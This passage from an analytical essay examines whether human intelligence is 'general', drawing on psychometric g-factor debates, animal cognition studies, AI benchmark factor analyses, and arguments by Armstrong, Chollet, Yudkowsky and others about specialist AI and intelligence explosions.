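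Hassabis's statement would not be literally true even with unlimited time, because Legg proved that for every computable predictor there is a sequence it fails to predict. Perhaps Hassabis meant that a brain with enough time and memory could do any computable task once it had the right instructions. This is much easier to defend, but it is also true of a phone with enough time and memory.

In the view of one participant in a long debate on LessWrong, a mind must be able to build a model of anything, which requires Turing-completeness, and must also have a method of planning that works with any model it builds. They called this planning method general intelligence and thought that a mind either has it or doesn't. For example, if you had completely forgotten noughts and crosses, and somebody explained the rules and gave you an hour to think, you would probably easily beat a machine that moves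 at random. You would see that the centre square is valuable before playing a single game, even in your head. Other animals, according to this participant, have to learn such things from experience.

The other participant replied that ordinary computers passed the Turing-completeness threshold decades ago, and that programmers have since combined them with planning methods in many ways without a sudden leap in ability. A simple machine can be universal, but that doesn't make it easy to find a program that does what one wants. On this view, the useful part of human intelligence is the huge stock of concepts and methods people have built up, and there may be no special algorithm behind it. Animals can't learn a game from its rules because they have no language in which anyone could explain them.

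The noughts-and-crosses example supports the second participant more than the first. A short program given the rules in a formal language can examine every possible game (fewer than 400,000 sequences of moves) and play perfectly without any experience, so the ability to plan from rules alone doesn't make people unusual. People can also learn the rules from a casual explanation in English and plan in situations far too complicated to search completely, but the example doesn't show that a single algorithm produces these abilities.

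The physicist David Deutsch also thinks the ability is different in kind from anything other animals have. *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a forum post with extracts from his essay "Creative Blocks", includes his argument that humans have it and apes don't, so the information for it must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. One commenter replied that intelligence might need four components, of which chimpanzees have three. The fourth would then account for the whole difference between the species but be useless without the other three, so a small genetic difference doesn't mean that intelligence takes little information to build. The post itself suggests that culture could also explain part of the difference.

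If humans are past such a threshold, we might expect them to be able to explain anything that can be explained. The first participant in the LessWrong debate accepted that they could, within the limits of working memory, and argued that people have never found anything they can't model. The participant added that people can work out why any animal does what it does, whereas if intelligence were only a collection of specialised skills, we might see octopuses succeed by methods no human could follow.

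LeCun's point about heat weakens this evidence, because something that people couldn't model might look random to them. The second participant instead replied that animals and the rest of nature did start out incomprehensible to us, and became less so as language allowed people to combine what they had learned over many generations. But this is a claim about what a society can understand, and the first participant was describing a property of each person's mind.

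### One person, a person with a computer, and a society

The 747 and the moon rocket are the work of very large groups of people with computers, libraries and centuries of inherited knowledge. The chess player and the child with the scrambled nerve are on their own. Many of the examples in the dispute give different answers depending on who is doing the task:

| Task | One person without aids | One person with a computer | A society |
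|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply two ten-digit numbers | Few can do it in their heads | Yes | Yes |
| Beat today's best chess programs | No | Only with an even better program | Yes, by developing one |
| Make sense of signals from a scrambled optic nerve | Probably not | Probably | Probably |
| Build a moon rocket | No | No | Yes |

Computers complicate the comparison, because a person who copies moves from a chess program contributes nothing to the result. Yampolskiy expects that people who merge with advanced AI would also contribute nothing and become a useless bottleneck. Writing the chess program is much more impressive, so if people took Armstrong's test with a computer, it would matter whether they wrote their own programs or used existing ones.

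Yampolskiy also claims that a single agent combining the abilities of all the AI programs of 2020 would have outperformed any one person on average across all possible problems, but perhaps not humanity as a whole. He reasons that people can't easily transfer their skills to each other, while a program can include many other programs. He underrates teaching and the division of labour, which lets a surgeon use a scalpel without knowing how to make one.

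One explanation attributes human generality mostly to society. People may solve so many kinds of problems because they can learn what others have already worked out, even if they are not intrinsically much better at solving new ones. Humans had much the same brains during the long Stone Age as they do today, but they can now solve a far larger range of problems. If the brain hasn't changed much, education and access to information must explain most of the increase.

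This accounts well for the difference between people then and people now. It doesn't explain why only humans accumulated so much, since a chimpanzee that grew up in a university still wouldn't pick up calculus. A commenter on *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* recalled reading that chimpanzees have invented more advanced tools, including spears for hunting bush babies. The inventions don't last, the commenter said, because chimpanzees seem to pass the methods on by accident instead of teaching them. If so, the important difference would be a talent for teaching and copying. Others suspect that our ancestors needed some extra mental ability before culture could take off, or that human hands made intelligence more useful to us than it was to other animals.

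In the LessWrong debate, one participant thought that an animal can't have language and culture without a general planning ability, so the two always come together. The other thought that language and culture were enough to explain the difference between humans and other animals. Watching adult humans can't settle this, because they all have language, culture and a general planning ability. Comparing apes with children too young to have absorbed much culture is more informative. If the children are ahead mainly when they can first watch someone solve the problem, social learning is the better explanation. If they are just as far ahead on puzzles they have to solve alone, they probably have a broader advantage.

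The experiment with Good and Evil fits the cultural explanation fairly well, since hardly anything the participants had learned at university was useful in it. But they had only minutes, rather than the centuries a culture has, and they couldn't tell the next participant what they had found out.

### Disputes about the word and disputes about people

Part of the disagreement is only about terminology. In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun called "artificial general intelligence" a misnomer because, he said, human intelligence is quite specialised. He prefers "Advanced Machine Intelligence", or AMI. Those who call human intelligence general don't claim that humans can do everything. Yudkowsky and Soares say that human intelligence is not universal and that generality comes in degrees, and they admit that they can't define it formally. On LeCun's side, Goldfeder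 and colleagues say that people can do or quickly learn a wide range of incredible things.

The two sides have similar ideas about intelligence. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* reports that LeCun likes a saying based on the psychologist Jean Piaget, that intelligence is "what you do when you don't know". Yudkowsky and Soares similarly advise judging generality by how much something learns, not how much it knows. They compare someone who memorises the route to each shop with someone who studies a map of the town. The first may be quicker on familiar routes, but the second can find her way to new places and plan around traffic.

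Chollet's vocabulary would remove some of the confusion. He uses "generality" for the ability to handle tasks across the whole of human experience, and "universality" for the ability to handle any task that anyone could practically tackle in our universe. By these definitions, humans have generality but perhaps not universality. Chollet says this makes humans general only in a limited sense. Goldfeder and colleagues call limited generality a contradiction in terms, but it seems no more contradictory than calling a hospital general when it can't treat every disease. Their reply to such objections is that words matter a lot when they define the goal of a research field.

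Better terms wouldn't end the dispute, though, because Goldfeder and colleagues deny confusing two ideas. They think people have neither universal intelligence nor the ability to learn every computable task given enough time and resources. Legg's theorem supports them on the second point if people's guesses are computable, but it also applies to every machine. It is still an open question whether people are worse than other learners in ways that practice can't fix. Showing this would require a task that has a fairly simple solution and that some program can learn, but that people can't learn from the same information however long they try.

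Researchers could look for such tasks without surgery. They could train people for several months to find the longest route between cities and see whether they become as good at it as they are at finding the shortest. If they do, the difference was only a starting bias. The retina pictures would make a better test, because people presumably begin with no useful knowledge about them. Volunteers could study thousands of pictures, learn after each guess whether the person smokes, and then judge new ones. If they stayed at chance while a program trained on the same pictures did well, that would be a real blind spot. Yampolskiy lists identifying smokers from retina pictures among the tasks that people are unlikely to be able to learn, but he doesn't describe any attempt to teach it.

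## Whether intelligence can be ranked on a single scale

A real blind spot would reveal one gap in one species. Armstrong thought that finding humans to be general intelligences would reveal much more, because he took this to be strong evidence for the "single-ish scale" he mentioned in the comments on *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*. On such a scale, every mind would rank roughly above or below every other, and a higher-ranked mind would do better at most things.

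Ranking intelligence on a single scale would require more than a good human score on random machines. Abilities would also have to rise together, so that whoever is better at random machines tends to be better at languages, navigation and everything else. This would have to hold for all minds, including ones that work nothing like ours.

A high average score can't show that abilities rise together. Suppose 100 people average 80% on random machines and 80% on a vocabulary test. The averages would be the same whether the people who did best with the machines had the largest vocabularies or the smallest. Only comparing each person's scores on both tests would show whether the two abilities rise together, but Armstrong's test was about how well people do overall.

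A good score would still suggest that people use the same capacity for many purposes, because natural selection would hardly have produced a separate ability for random machines. The machines would have to be hard enough, since most small ones halt early or loop. But even a perfect correlation among human abilities would be a fact about human brains, and would not show that abilities rise together in all minds. Armstrong seems to have known this, because in the same discussion he attributed the correlation among human abilities to specialised submodules and said it "need not exist for AIs".

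He also gave an example of minds that don't fit well on a single scale. Each mind has social, spatial and scientific abilities, each scored from 0 to 100, and its overall power is the three scores multiplied together.

| Abilities (social, spatial, scientific) | Power |
|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 1,000 |
| 20, 20, 5 | 2,000 |
| 100, 5, 5 | 2,500 |

The most powerful of the three is worse than the weakest at two of the three abilities. Armstrong supposed that all three might take the same effort to build, and that combining specialists might work badly. In his example, putting (100, 5, 5) and (5, 100, 5) into one brain gives only (21, 21, 5), whose power of 2,205 is lower than that of either specialist alone. He offered this as a possibility and had no evidence that real minds behave this way.

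### What the g factor measures

The best evidence that abilities rise together comes from people. In the early 1900s, the psychologist Charles Spearman suggested that a pupil's mark in each subject reflects a general ability, a separate ability for that subject, and chance. Pupils who do well in English would then tend to do well in mathematics because both marks depend partly on the general ability, which psychologists now call g.

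Researchers estimate g from a table of correlations. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means that they have no such relation. The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2007), in *g, a Statistical Myth*, gives this example with five tests:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.24 |
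| Test 2 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Test 3 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| Test 4 | 0.77 | 0.25 | 0.82 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Test 5 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Loading on the factor | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Factor analysis looks for the single quantity, or factor, that best accounts for the correlations. A test's loading is its correlation with that factor, and the square of the loading is the share of the variation in the test's scores that the factor accounts for. That share is 61% for Test 1 but only 8% for Test 2. The average over all five tests is 56%, which is higher than is usual for real intelligence tests. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) puts the usual figure for people at around 40%.

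Shalizi's computer generated these test scores for 1,000 imaginary people, using positive correlations it had picked at random. When all the correlations in a table are positive, there must mathematically be a factor on which every test loads positively. Finding such a factor in real scores therefore adds nothing to the observation that the tests correlate positively.

A stricter check is whether the factor reproduces the table. If a single common cause produced all the correlations, the correlation between two tests would equal the product of their loadings. For Tests 1 and 5, that product is 0.78 × 0.67, or 0.52, but the actual correlation is 0.24. Spearman's original theory failed this kind of check once researchers had larger and more varied sets of scores. Psychologists responded by adding narrower factors below g, such as verbal or spatial ability.

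The g factor describes a population, so it also doesn't measure how able anyone is in absolute terms. If everybody's score on every test rose by 20 points, all the correlations would stay the same, and so would g's share of the variation. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* points out that g doesn't measure how general any one agent is either. A strong g factor could appear in a species that is bad at everything and be absent in one that is brilliant at everything.

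### One common ability or many shared parts

Tests can correlate even if no ability is common to all of them. Suppose two tests each draw on 100 independent abilities of equal importance, and share 50 of them. Their scores will correlate at 0.5, because half of what determines one score also determines the other.

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made this argument in 1914, and Shalizi simulated a version of it. Shalizi invented 11 tests that drew on 2,766 independent abilities. Of these, 500 were in a shared pool, and each of the others was used by only one test. Only three abilities were part of every test. Among 1,000 simulated people, a single factor accounted for 48% of the variation in scores, and the scores passed a standard check for whether one factor is enough. Over a thousand repetitions with new tests, a single factor accounted for an average of 29% of the variation.

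Shalizi accepts that a single underlying ability may exist, and he doesn't think the mind consists of thousands of independent abilities. But he compares factor analysis to a stopped watch, which may happen to show the right time but gives no evidence of what time it is. He also suspects that the correlations between intelligence tests result partly from how the tests are designed, since a new test would struggle to be accepted if it didn't correlate with the established ones.

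*Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, a reply to Shalizi, has a good answer to the point about test design. Several psychologists who rejected g built tests to measure separate abilities, and their tests correlated anyway. For example, the 29 parts of the 1989 revision of the Woodcock-Johnson test were supposed to measure nine broad abilities, yet every correlation between the parts was positive, from 0.05 to 0.73. In a study of twins and their families, people took 42 tests from three sets, and all 861 correlations were positive. The g factors from the three sets were statistically indistinguishable.

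The reply is less decisive about what causes the correlations. It notes that brain damage can severely impair one ability and spare another that normally correlates strongly with it, which is hard for Thomson's theory to explain if the two share many parts. The abilities behave more like two electric motors running off one battery, which both slow down as the battery runs low, although breaking one leaves the other unharmed. The reply concedes that the two theories account for the correlations equally well and that a modified version of Thomson's could probably fit the other evidence. A third explanation is that abilities start out independent and help each other develop during childhood.

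The reason human abilities correlate may not matter much for ranking people. *Is Psychometric g a Myth?* compares g with height, which is the sum of many separate bones but can still be used to put people in order. The reason does matter a great deal when considering other minds. If human abilities correlate because they share parts, there is no reason to expect the same correlations in a mind with different parts. If they correlate because they all depend on something like the brain's overall speed, other minds might have an equivalent, though someone would have to find it.

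### Mice, birds and apes

Animals provide a partial test, since their brains differ from ours to varying degrees. The evidence is best for mice. Researchers usually give them five learning tasks, including finding the way through a maze, telling smells apart and learning to fear a signal. Burkart and colleagues report that one factor, g, typically accounts for 30% to 40% of the variation in performance. Mice with a high g were also better at working out by exclusion what an unfamiliar item meant, a simple form of reasoning.

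Results for great apes are less consistent. In one study that Burkart and colleagues review, 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children did a set of 16 physical and social tasks. Their scores produced two factors for the chimpanzees and three for the children, with no clear g in either group. In a later study, 99 chimpanzees did 13 of the 16 tasks, and their scores did show a g factor. A set of tasks can fail to show g even in human children, so failing to find it in another species is weak evidence that the species lacks it.

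The averages from the first study are more relevant to a scale that covers several species. The children and chimpanzees did equally well on physical tasks, and both did better than orangutans. On social tasks, the children did better than both apes. A single score could rank the three species, but it would hide that the children outperformed chimpanzees only on social tasks.

Some abilities in other species clearly vary independently. Birds that store food, for example, can have an exceptional memory for places without being unusually good at anything else. Most birds that researchers have tested do show something like g, according to *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, but tests of song sparrows found two factors, possibly because individual birds performed inconsistently from year to year.

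Burkart and colleagues distinguish g, a factor that comes from comparing individuals within a species, from G, a factor that comes from comparing species. A mouse with a high g is only good compared with other mice, so even if mice and people both have a g factor, this doesn't put them on the same scale. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* adds that the mechanisms behind g may differ between animals and people. Animals may rely more on learning associations, while people may be more likely to look for rules.

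Some critics reject any inference from the statistics to the mind. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, call general intelligence "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait". Arden and Zietsch (2017) make much the same objection in the title of their paper, *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*, and are also concerned about ranking species. Burkart and colleagues partly agree. They say researchers still need to show that the factor in animals, especially primates, reflects flexible reasoning. The mouse experiments with reasoning tasks are a first step towards showing this.

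### Factors in AI benchmark scores

Armstrong remarked that the correlation seen in humans need not exist in machines, and AI models are probably the closest thing to a test of this. Researchers treat each model like a person taking mental tests, with each benchmark (a standard set of questions or tasks) as one test.

So far, language models that score well on one test tend to score well on others. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found a general factor among language models. They call it "artificial general ability" instead of intelligence, because a model might score well through something closer to achievement, as a pupil might through years of schooling. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared models' rankings on 17 benchmarks in *benchmark correlations*. The median correlation was 0.73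 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, although some of these correlations could rest on as few as five models.

Another common method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation, then finds further sums that capture what is left. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounts for about half the variation, and every benchmark has a positive weight in it. The title jokingly names a second component after Anthropic's Claude models.

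*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) extended the analysis to changes over time, using 14 benchmarks and 39 models from 2019 to 2025. The "G" in the title is the general factor. A fall in this factor could mean that models have become more specialised, as companies train some mainly for coding and others for conversation. It could also come from a change in the benchmarks.

The effect of the benchmarks can be large. Suppose that any two mathematics benchmarks correlate at 0.9, as do any two vision benchmarks, but a mathematics benchmark and a vision benchmark correlate at only 0.2.

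| Set of benchmarks | Share of the first component | Share of the second component |
|---|---|---|
| Four in mathematics | 92.5% | 2.5% |
| Two in mathematics and two in vision | 57.5% | 37.5% |

The models are the same in both rows. Someone who tested them only on mathematics would conclude that they differ on a single scale, while someone who tested them on both subjects would find two abilities. The choice of tests also affects the result from Shalizi's random table, though less. When he dropped Test 2, which fitted the factor badly, the factor's share rose from 56% to 68%.

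The strength of the general factor also depends on which models are sampled. A sample that runs from the small language models of 2019 to the much larger ones of 2025 will tend to produce a strong one because the later models are better at nearly everything. Similarly, shoe size correlates with vocabulary among children aged 4 to 14 because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Among models released in the same month, the factor could be much weaker. The *ADELE technical blog* gives two main reasons why different studies have found one, two or three factors in language models: the models keep changing, and the benchmarks cover too little of what a mind could do. The Epoch AI analysis that found two components, for instance, used mostly reasoning and mathematics benchmarks.

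A strong factor in benchmark scores also may not predict anything outside them. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) argues that benchmarks meant to measure intelligence don't predict which models people prefer or which do better on real-world tasks.

### The case against a linear scale

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel reject what they call the linear model, in which AI progresses from narrow ability to human-level general intelligence and then to superintelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. A mind is more general if it can achieve more kinds of goals in more kinds of environments.

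A mind can be good with some of the many possible goals and environments and bad with others. Turning this into one number requires dividing the goals and environments into types and deciding how much each type counts. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that no way of doing this is uniquely right. One formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but another that is about equally plausible would give a very different result. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence has the same problem in a mathematical form, because the choice of reference machine sets the weights.

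Human-level intelligence is a poor reference point for similar reasons. People learn languages easily but are bad at abstract logic, have a tiny working memory, and can't detect electric fields in water as some fish can. Chilson and Schwitzgebel see no principled reason to treat this mixture as the standard. They call human minds "familiar" and AI "strange", meaning that AI combines strengths and weaknesses in ways people aren't used to. An AI system might become better than people at most things without ever resembling a person.

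An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle has made an error no person would make. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare this error to an optical illusion, which fools nearly everyone without showing that people are stupid. On their view, the error doesn't place the classifier far below humans, because intelligence isn't a single scale. By the same reasoning, a language model's high score on an IQ test doesn't show that it has the other abilities that go with such a score in people.

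This argument is convincing against an exact scale, but it counts less against a rough one the more strongly abilities correlate. Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow for this when they say that a single number loses a huge amount of information to the extent that correlations are weak.

### When a rough ordering is enough

The choice of weights affects only some rankings. Suppose system A scores 90 in mathematics and 40 in vision, B scores 60 in both, and C scores 50 and 30. C comes last whatever the weights are, because A and B beat it at both. The order of A and B depends on the weights. With equal weights, A leads by 65 to 60, but if vision counts three times as much as mathematics, B leads by 60 to 52.5.

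Strong correlations make cases like A and B less common. If every pair of benchmarks correlated at 0.73, and two people each averaged scores over eight benchmarks with none in common, the two averages would still correlate at about 0.96. Their rankings would differ mainly in the order of close rivals. If the benchmarks correlated at only 0.1, the two averages would correlate at about 0.47, and the ranking would depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks.

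The best defence of a single scale is that a rough ordering is probably enough for some questions, such as whether AI models have improved since 2023. Epoch AI uses a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a "general capability" score. The index can compare models from different years even after the newer ones have reached the top of the older benchmarks.

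Some participants in Armstrong's discussion had a similar argument about a "sports quotient". One said that a general score for athletic ability makes sense because someone who weighs 150 pounds will usually beat someone who weighs 500 at tennis, sprinting or football. Another replied that Olympic athletes have a wide range of body types because each sport favours a different one. Both can be right, since the score separates fit people from unfit ones but doesn't help much in deciding whether a champion weightlifter is more athletic than a champion marathon runner.

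Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept this kind of ordering in easy cases, such as chess programs and self-driving cars, which they say are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. The disagreement is therefore about minds that each do much better than the other at many things, such as people and today's language models. The correlations among benchmarks don't help here, because they come from comparing language models with one another. They show that a model that beats other models at coding will probably beat them at mathematics too, but not how to weigh its coding against a person's ability to cook in a stranger's kitchen.

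A set of scores can be more useful than a single score for comparing people and models. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* rates the demands of tasks on 18 scales and uses 63 tasks to build ability profiles of 15 language models. These profiles can be used to predict how a model will do on a task it hasn't tried. An employer choosing between a person and a model for a job could compare them on the abilities the job requires, without deciding which is more intelligent.

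## Which arguments about AI depend on human generality

Several well-known arguments about AI use the word "general", or borrow it from a claim about humans, though an employer can choose between a person and a model without it. Some of these claims about humans concern what people can already do, some concern what they can learn, and one concerns what they could ever understand. Evidence that humans are specialised therefore refutes some of the arguments but does not affect others.

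### Humans as proof of what machines can do

Human brains are physical objects that evolution produced without planning, so many people infer that a machine with human-level intelligence must be possible. This argument requires humans to be general only in the sense that they cover the human range of tasks, which they do by definition. If humans are specialised, the argument still implies that a machine with the same specialities is possible, and such a machine would matter a great deal. Goldfeder and colleagues, who deny that humans are general, point out that people are useful anyway, so AI could be groundbreaking without being general either.

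People who reject the argument usually have other reasons, such as doubting that the brain works mechanically. The argument's main limitation is that it doesn't support claims about intelligence above the human level. If people score badly across all computable environments, their existence is not evidence that a physical system could score well.

### Generalists that specialise

In *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, Armstrong questioned the claim that one of the best ways to achieve a goal in a particular domain is to build a general intelligence and let it specialise. People look like an example, because the same kind of brain can learn many trades. "General" here refers to the ability to learn.

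Wei Dai defended the claim with an argument from evolution. If purpose-built minds were the better route, evolution might have produced a specialist species for every economic and ecological niche, but humans learned to fill many of them instead. Wei Dai said that anyone who rejects the claim needs another explanation for why humans fill so many niches.

Armstrong didn't find the comparison with evolution very informative. He replied that most animal intelligence is extremely specialised, and that human intelligence may have grown mainly through competition among humans. He accepted that "a minimum of understanding and planning go a long way", but added that human societies became powerful slowly, by building on what earlier generations had done.

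The speed of human learning would also explain what Wei Dai observed. People have been programming electronic computers for three or four generations, and natural selection can't produce a new kind of mind in that time. Where it had millions of years, it did produce specialists, such as bees that build hives and beavers that build dams. So the human record shows that a fast learner reaches new niches first, but not that it would beat a specialist deliberately built by engineers, who, unlike evolution, can build one in a few years.

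Goldfeder and colleagues think specialised AI systems will outperform general ones because resources are limited. Their main example is AlphaFold, an AI system that made major progress in predicting protein structures by concentrating on that one task. They expect a system that has to both predict protein structures and fold laundry to be worse at the protein task than a specialist, unless it contains specialised parts. They say that training a system on several tasks can help when the tasks have a common structure, but can hurt when the tasks compete for the same capacity.

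The exception for specialised parts is large, because a system that sends each problem to the right internal specialist is general as far as its users are concerned. Humans also designed AlphaFold, even though evolution hadn't prepared them for protein research, so it is an example of general learners producing a specialist. One commenter asked Armstrong what to call an intelligence that specialises in creating other specialised intelligences, which would presumably count as general in the learning sense.

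If humans turned out to be poor general learners, the claim would lose its best-known example. It could still be true of machines, and engineers could test it by building both kinds.

### A model in which the specialist wins

Armstrong showed how the claim could fail using his three minds, whose power is the product of their social, spatial and scientific scores. If minds scoring (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5) take the same effort to build, someone who wants the most power should build the third, a specialist.

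Multiplying the scores favours balanced minds. Armstrong chose this rule to allow for Wei Dai's point, which he took to imply that a mind with a very low score in one area would lose to a more general one. Cutting two abilities from 10 to 5 divides the specialist's power by four, so its third ability must exceed 40 to beat (10, 10, 10) and 80 to beat (20, 20, 5). The specialist wins because Armstrong assumed that giving up ten points across two abilities adds ninety points to the third.

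The result reverses if the effort is the sum of the three scores. The specialist then requires an effort of 110. Splitting that effort evenly gives about 36.7 in each ability and a power of about 49,300, almost twenty times the specialist's. Under this assumption, an even split is always best. Armstrong gave two reasons why his own assumption about effort might be realistic: improving a social mind's spatial ability might upset a delicate balance in its brain, and self-improvement might be easier in narrow domains. He had no measurements for either.

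The rule for power matters as well, even if all three minds cost the same:

| Rule for power | (10, 10, 10) | (20, 20, 5) | (100, 5, 5) | Most powerful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the scores | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,500 | Specialist |
| Add the scores | 30 | 45 | 110 | Specialist |
| Take the lowest score | 10 | 5 | 5 | Generalist |

The model also assumes that specialists combine badly, so that (100, 5, 5) and (5, 100, 5) make only (21, 21, 5). If the combined mind kept the better score in each area, it would score (100, 100, 5) and have a power of 50,000. That is twenty times either specialist's power for about twice the effort.

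A commenter pointed out that the best method for combining the predictions of several programs is already known. Armstrong replied that this works for programs in the same area, while the hard part is connecting, say, a social program to a stock market predictor. The commenter answered that every prediction problem can in principle be turned into predicting a sequence of 0s and 1s, so there is only one area. Armstrong doubted that this was a good guide in practice, since people don't learn to socialise that way.

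None of these assumptions is about whether humans are general. The model led Armstrong to warn that the most dangerous AI might have minimal general ability and an overwhelming advantage in one narrow ability.

Some commenters thought that even the bare minimum was unnecessary. One gave the example of uploads, human minds copied into computers. A group of them running at a thousand times normal speed would be good only at what people are good at, but could still be an existential risk. A program that could only design weapons or viruses would be dangerous as soon as the wrong person got hold of it. Under Armstrong's formula, a program that scores (100, 0, 0) has no power. But if its user scores (10, 10, 10) and they combine perfectly, together they score (100, 10, 10), which gives them a power of 10,000, ten times the user's alone.

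A commenter on *Another type of intelligence explosion* was less worried, arguing that a system with no concept of minds, gravity or its own hardware might follow instructions too literally, but that the harm would be like that of a bulldozer with a brick on the accelerator. In the post, Armstrong was concerned that a narrow system could suddenly become competent in other areas. It might still be less intelligent than an average person outside its speciality, so people watching only for superhuman performance could miss the change. One commenter suggested regularly giving every AI system simple tests in a range of domains.

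### Machines that design better machines

The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers quotes Good's 1965 definition of an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine than any people can design. If people designed the first machine, it could therefore design one better than itself. The new machine could do the same, and so on.

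Good's definition covers all intellectual activities, but his argument uses only one, designing AI. A machine that was bad at poetry and cooking could start the process if it was good enough at that. According to the magazine The New Atlantis, Chalmers thinks the original system need not be very smart, as long as it can create something smarter than itself by a method that can keep working. He thinks the most plausible such method is simulated evolution, and that biological reproduction and brain emulation do not qualify.

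The process may not need a single system that improves itself. A report from the Future of Humanity Institute describes a large collection of AI services, including one that develops new services. Each service could have a limited job while the collection kept improving.

Humans can therefore be as specialised as LeCun thinks, provided they can build the first machine in the series. Whether the series becomes an explosion depends on how much each machine improves on the last. Suppose human design ability is 100 and the first machine reaches 150. If each later gain is half the previous one, the next machines reach 175 and 187.5, and none gets past 200. If each machine is instead 10% better than the last, ability doubles about every seven generations. The range of things people can learn doesn't determine which of these happens.

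Another argument for a sudden jump does rely on human generality. It starts from the claim in *Do any humans have the general-intelligence property?* that nearly all humans share one algorithm for general intelligence. If so, there is no reason for an AI with that algorithm to stop at the human level. According to the same answer, developers who meant to halt training at that level would probably miss the moment unless they had advanced tools for seeing inside the system. If human intelligence is instead a large collection of skills, there may be no single moment when an AI reaches the human level. An AI could still pass people quickly, but would be more likely to do so in different skills at different times.

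### Chollet's objection

Chollet attacked the intelligence explosion in a 2017 essay, partly on the ground that there is no such thing as general intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky went through it passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (The initials stand for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.)

Chollet argued that human intelligence specialises in the problem of being human. He asked whether a newly made human brain in an octopus's body could learn to use its eight limbs, or survive for more than a few days. A human brain comes with built-in expectations about hands that grab, a mouth that sucks and eyes on a moving head. He concluded that if intelligence depends on a particular body, environment and upbringing, improving the brain alone can't raise it without limit, just as speeding up the conveyor belt doesn't make a whole factory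 faster.

Chollet also cited the no free lunch theorem. Yudkowsky answered that learners can differ in generality even if none is best at everything, and he illustrated this with four ways of predicting a coin. One rule always gives heads a probability of 0.73, which is ideal for a coin that lands heads 73% of the time and useless for most others. Another, Laplace's Rule of Succession, uses the flips seen so far. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), which is about two thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. It soon does almost as well as the fixed rule on the 73% coin, and it can also learn that another coin lands heads only 7% of the time.

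If a sequence of coin tosses repeats heads, tails, tails, Laplace's Rule settles on about a one-third chance of heads for each toss, while a person spots the pattern and then predicts every toss. An ideal predictor that weighted every program by its simplicity would be even more general, but no computer could run it.

The example counters the claim that "general" has no meaning, because each of these predictors can handle nearly everything the previous one can, and more. It doesn't show that every pair of minds can be ranked this way, and a human and an octopus may not be. Yudkowsky thinks those two can be, since people can walk on the Moon and octopuses can't.

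On the octopus's body, he replied that people at a console could probably learn to control an octopus-like robot, as they learn to fly aeroplanes. Any learner needs some experience, but not necessarily a lot. Taking three days to learn to use a new body would hardly hold an AI back.

Specialisation could even make an intelligence explosion more likely. If evolution fitted people for being human rather than for designing AI, a machine built to design AI might easily do it better. Yudkowsky mentions this possibility, and Chollet's premise supports it.

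Chollet's better arguments don't depend on specialisation. He said that designing AI depends mostly on civilisation, with its books, computers and billions of people, and that improving one part of a system exposes bottlenecks in the others. Yudkowsky replied that human players had built up their knowledge of Go over many generations, and that AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with none of it, far surpassed them after three days of playing against itself. But Go has fixed rules, and a computer can play millions of games by itself. Research on proteins or AI often requires experiments that take time, so the example doesn't show how fast a machine could repeat the rest of human progress.

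Yudkowsky accepted that bottlenecks would slow progress down. He guessed that AI researchers who thought a thousand times faster might make progress only fifty times faster. That would still be very fast, but the figure is a guess, and the dispute depends on figures like it.

### What people could ever understand

Some people expect a superintelligence to solve problems faster than humanity, but not to solve any that humanity never could. Chimpanzees will never do physics however long they try, but on this view humans have crossed a threshold beyond which minds differ only in speed, memory and efficiency. No mind could then understand something that humans in principle cannot.

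This argument works only if humans are general in a much stronger sense than being able to run any program with pencil and paper. Suppose a Go program does ten billion calculations to choose a move. At one calculation per second, a person could check them all in about 317 years and confirm the choice, but still have no better explanation of the move than that the program chose it. To understand the move, the person would have to find a shorter account that makes sense of the calculations, and there may not be one that fits in a human mind.

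The argument fails if people have blind spots that practice can't remove. Its defenders can point out that nobody has named a useful problem that humanity could never solve, but people might not recognise such a problem. Defenders answer that people could at least state it, because human languages seem able to describe anything, but people can state many problems that they have no idea how to solve.

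The claim that humans are general intelligences becomes almost trivial if they can use any computer they like, because if humans can build a superintelligence, every problem it solves would count as one that humans with computers have solved.

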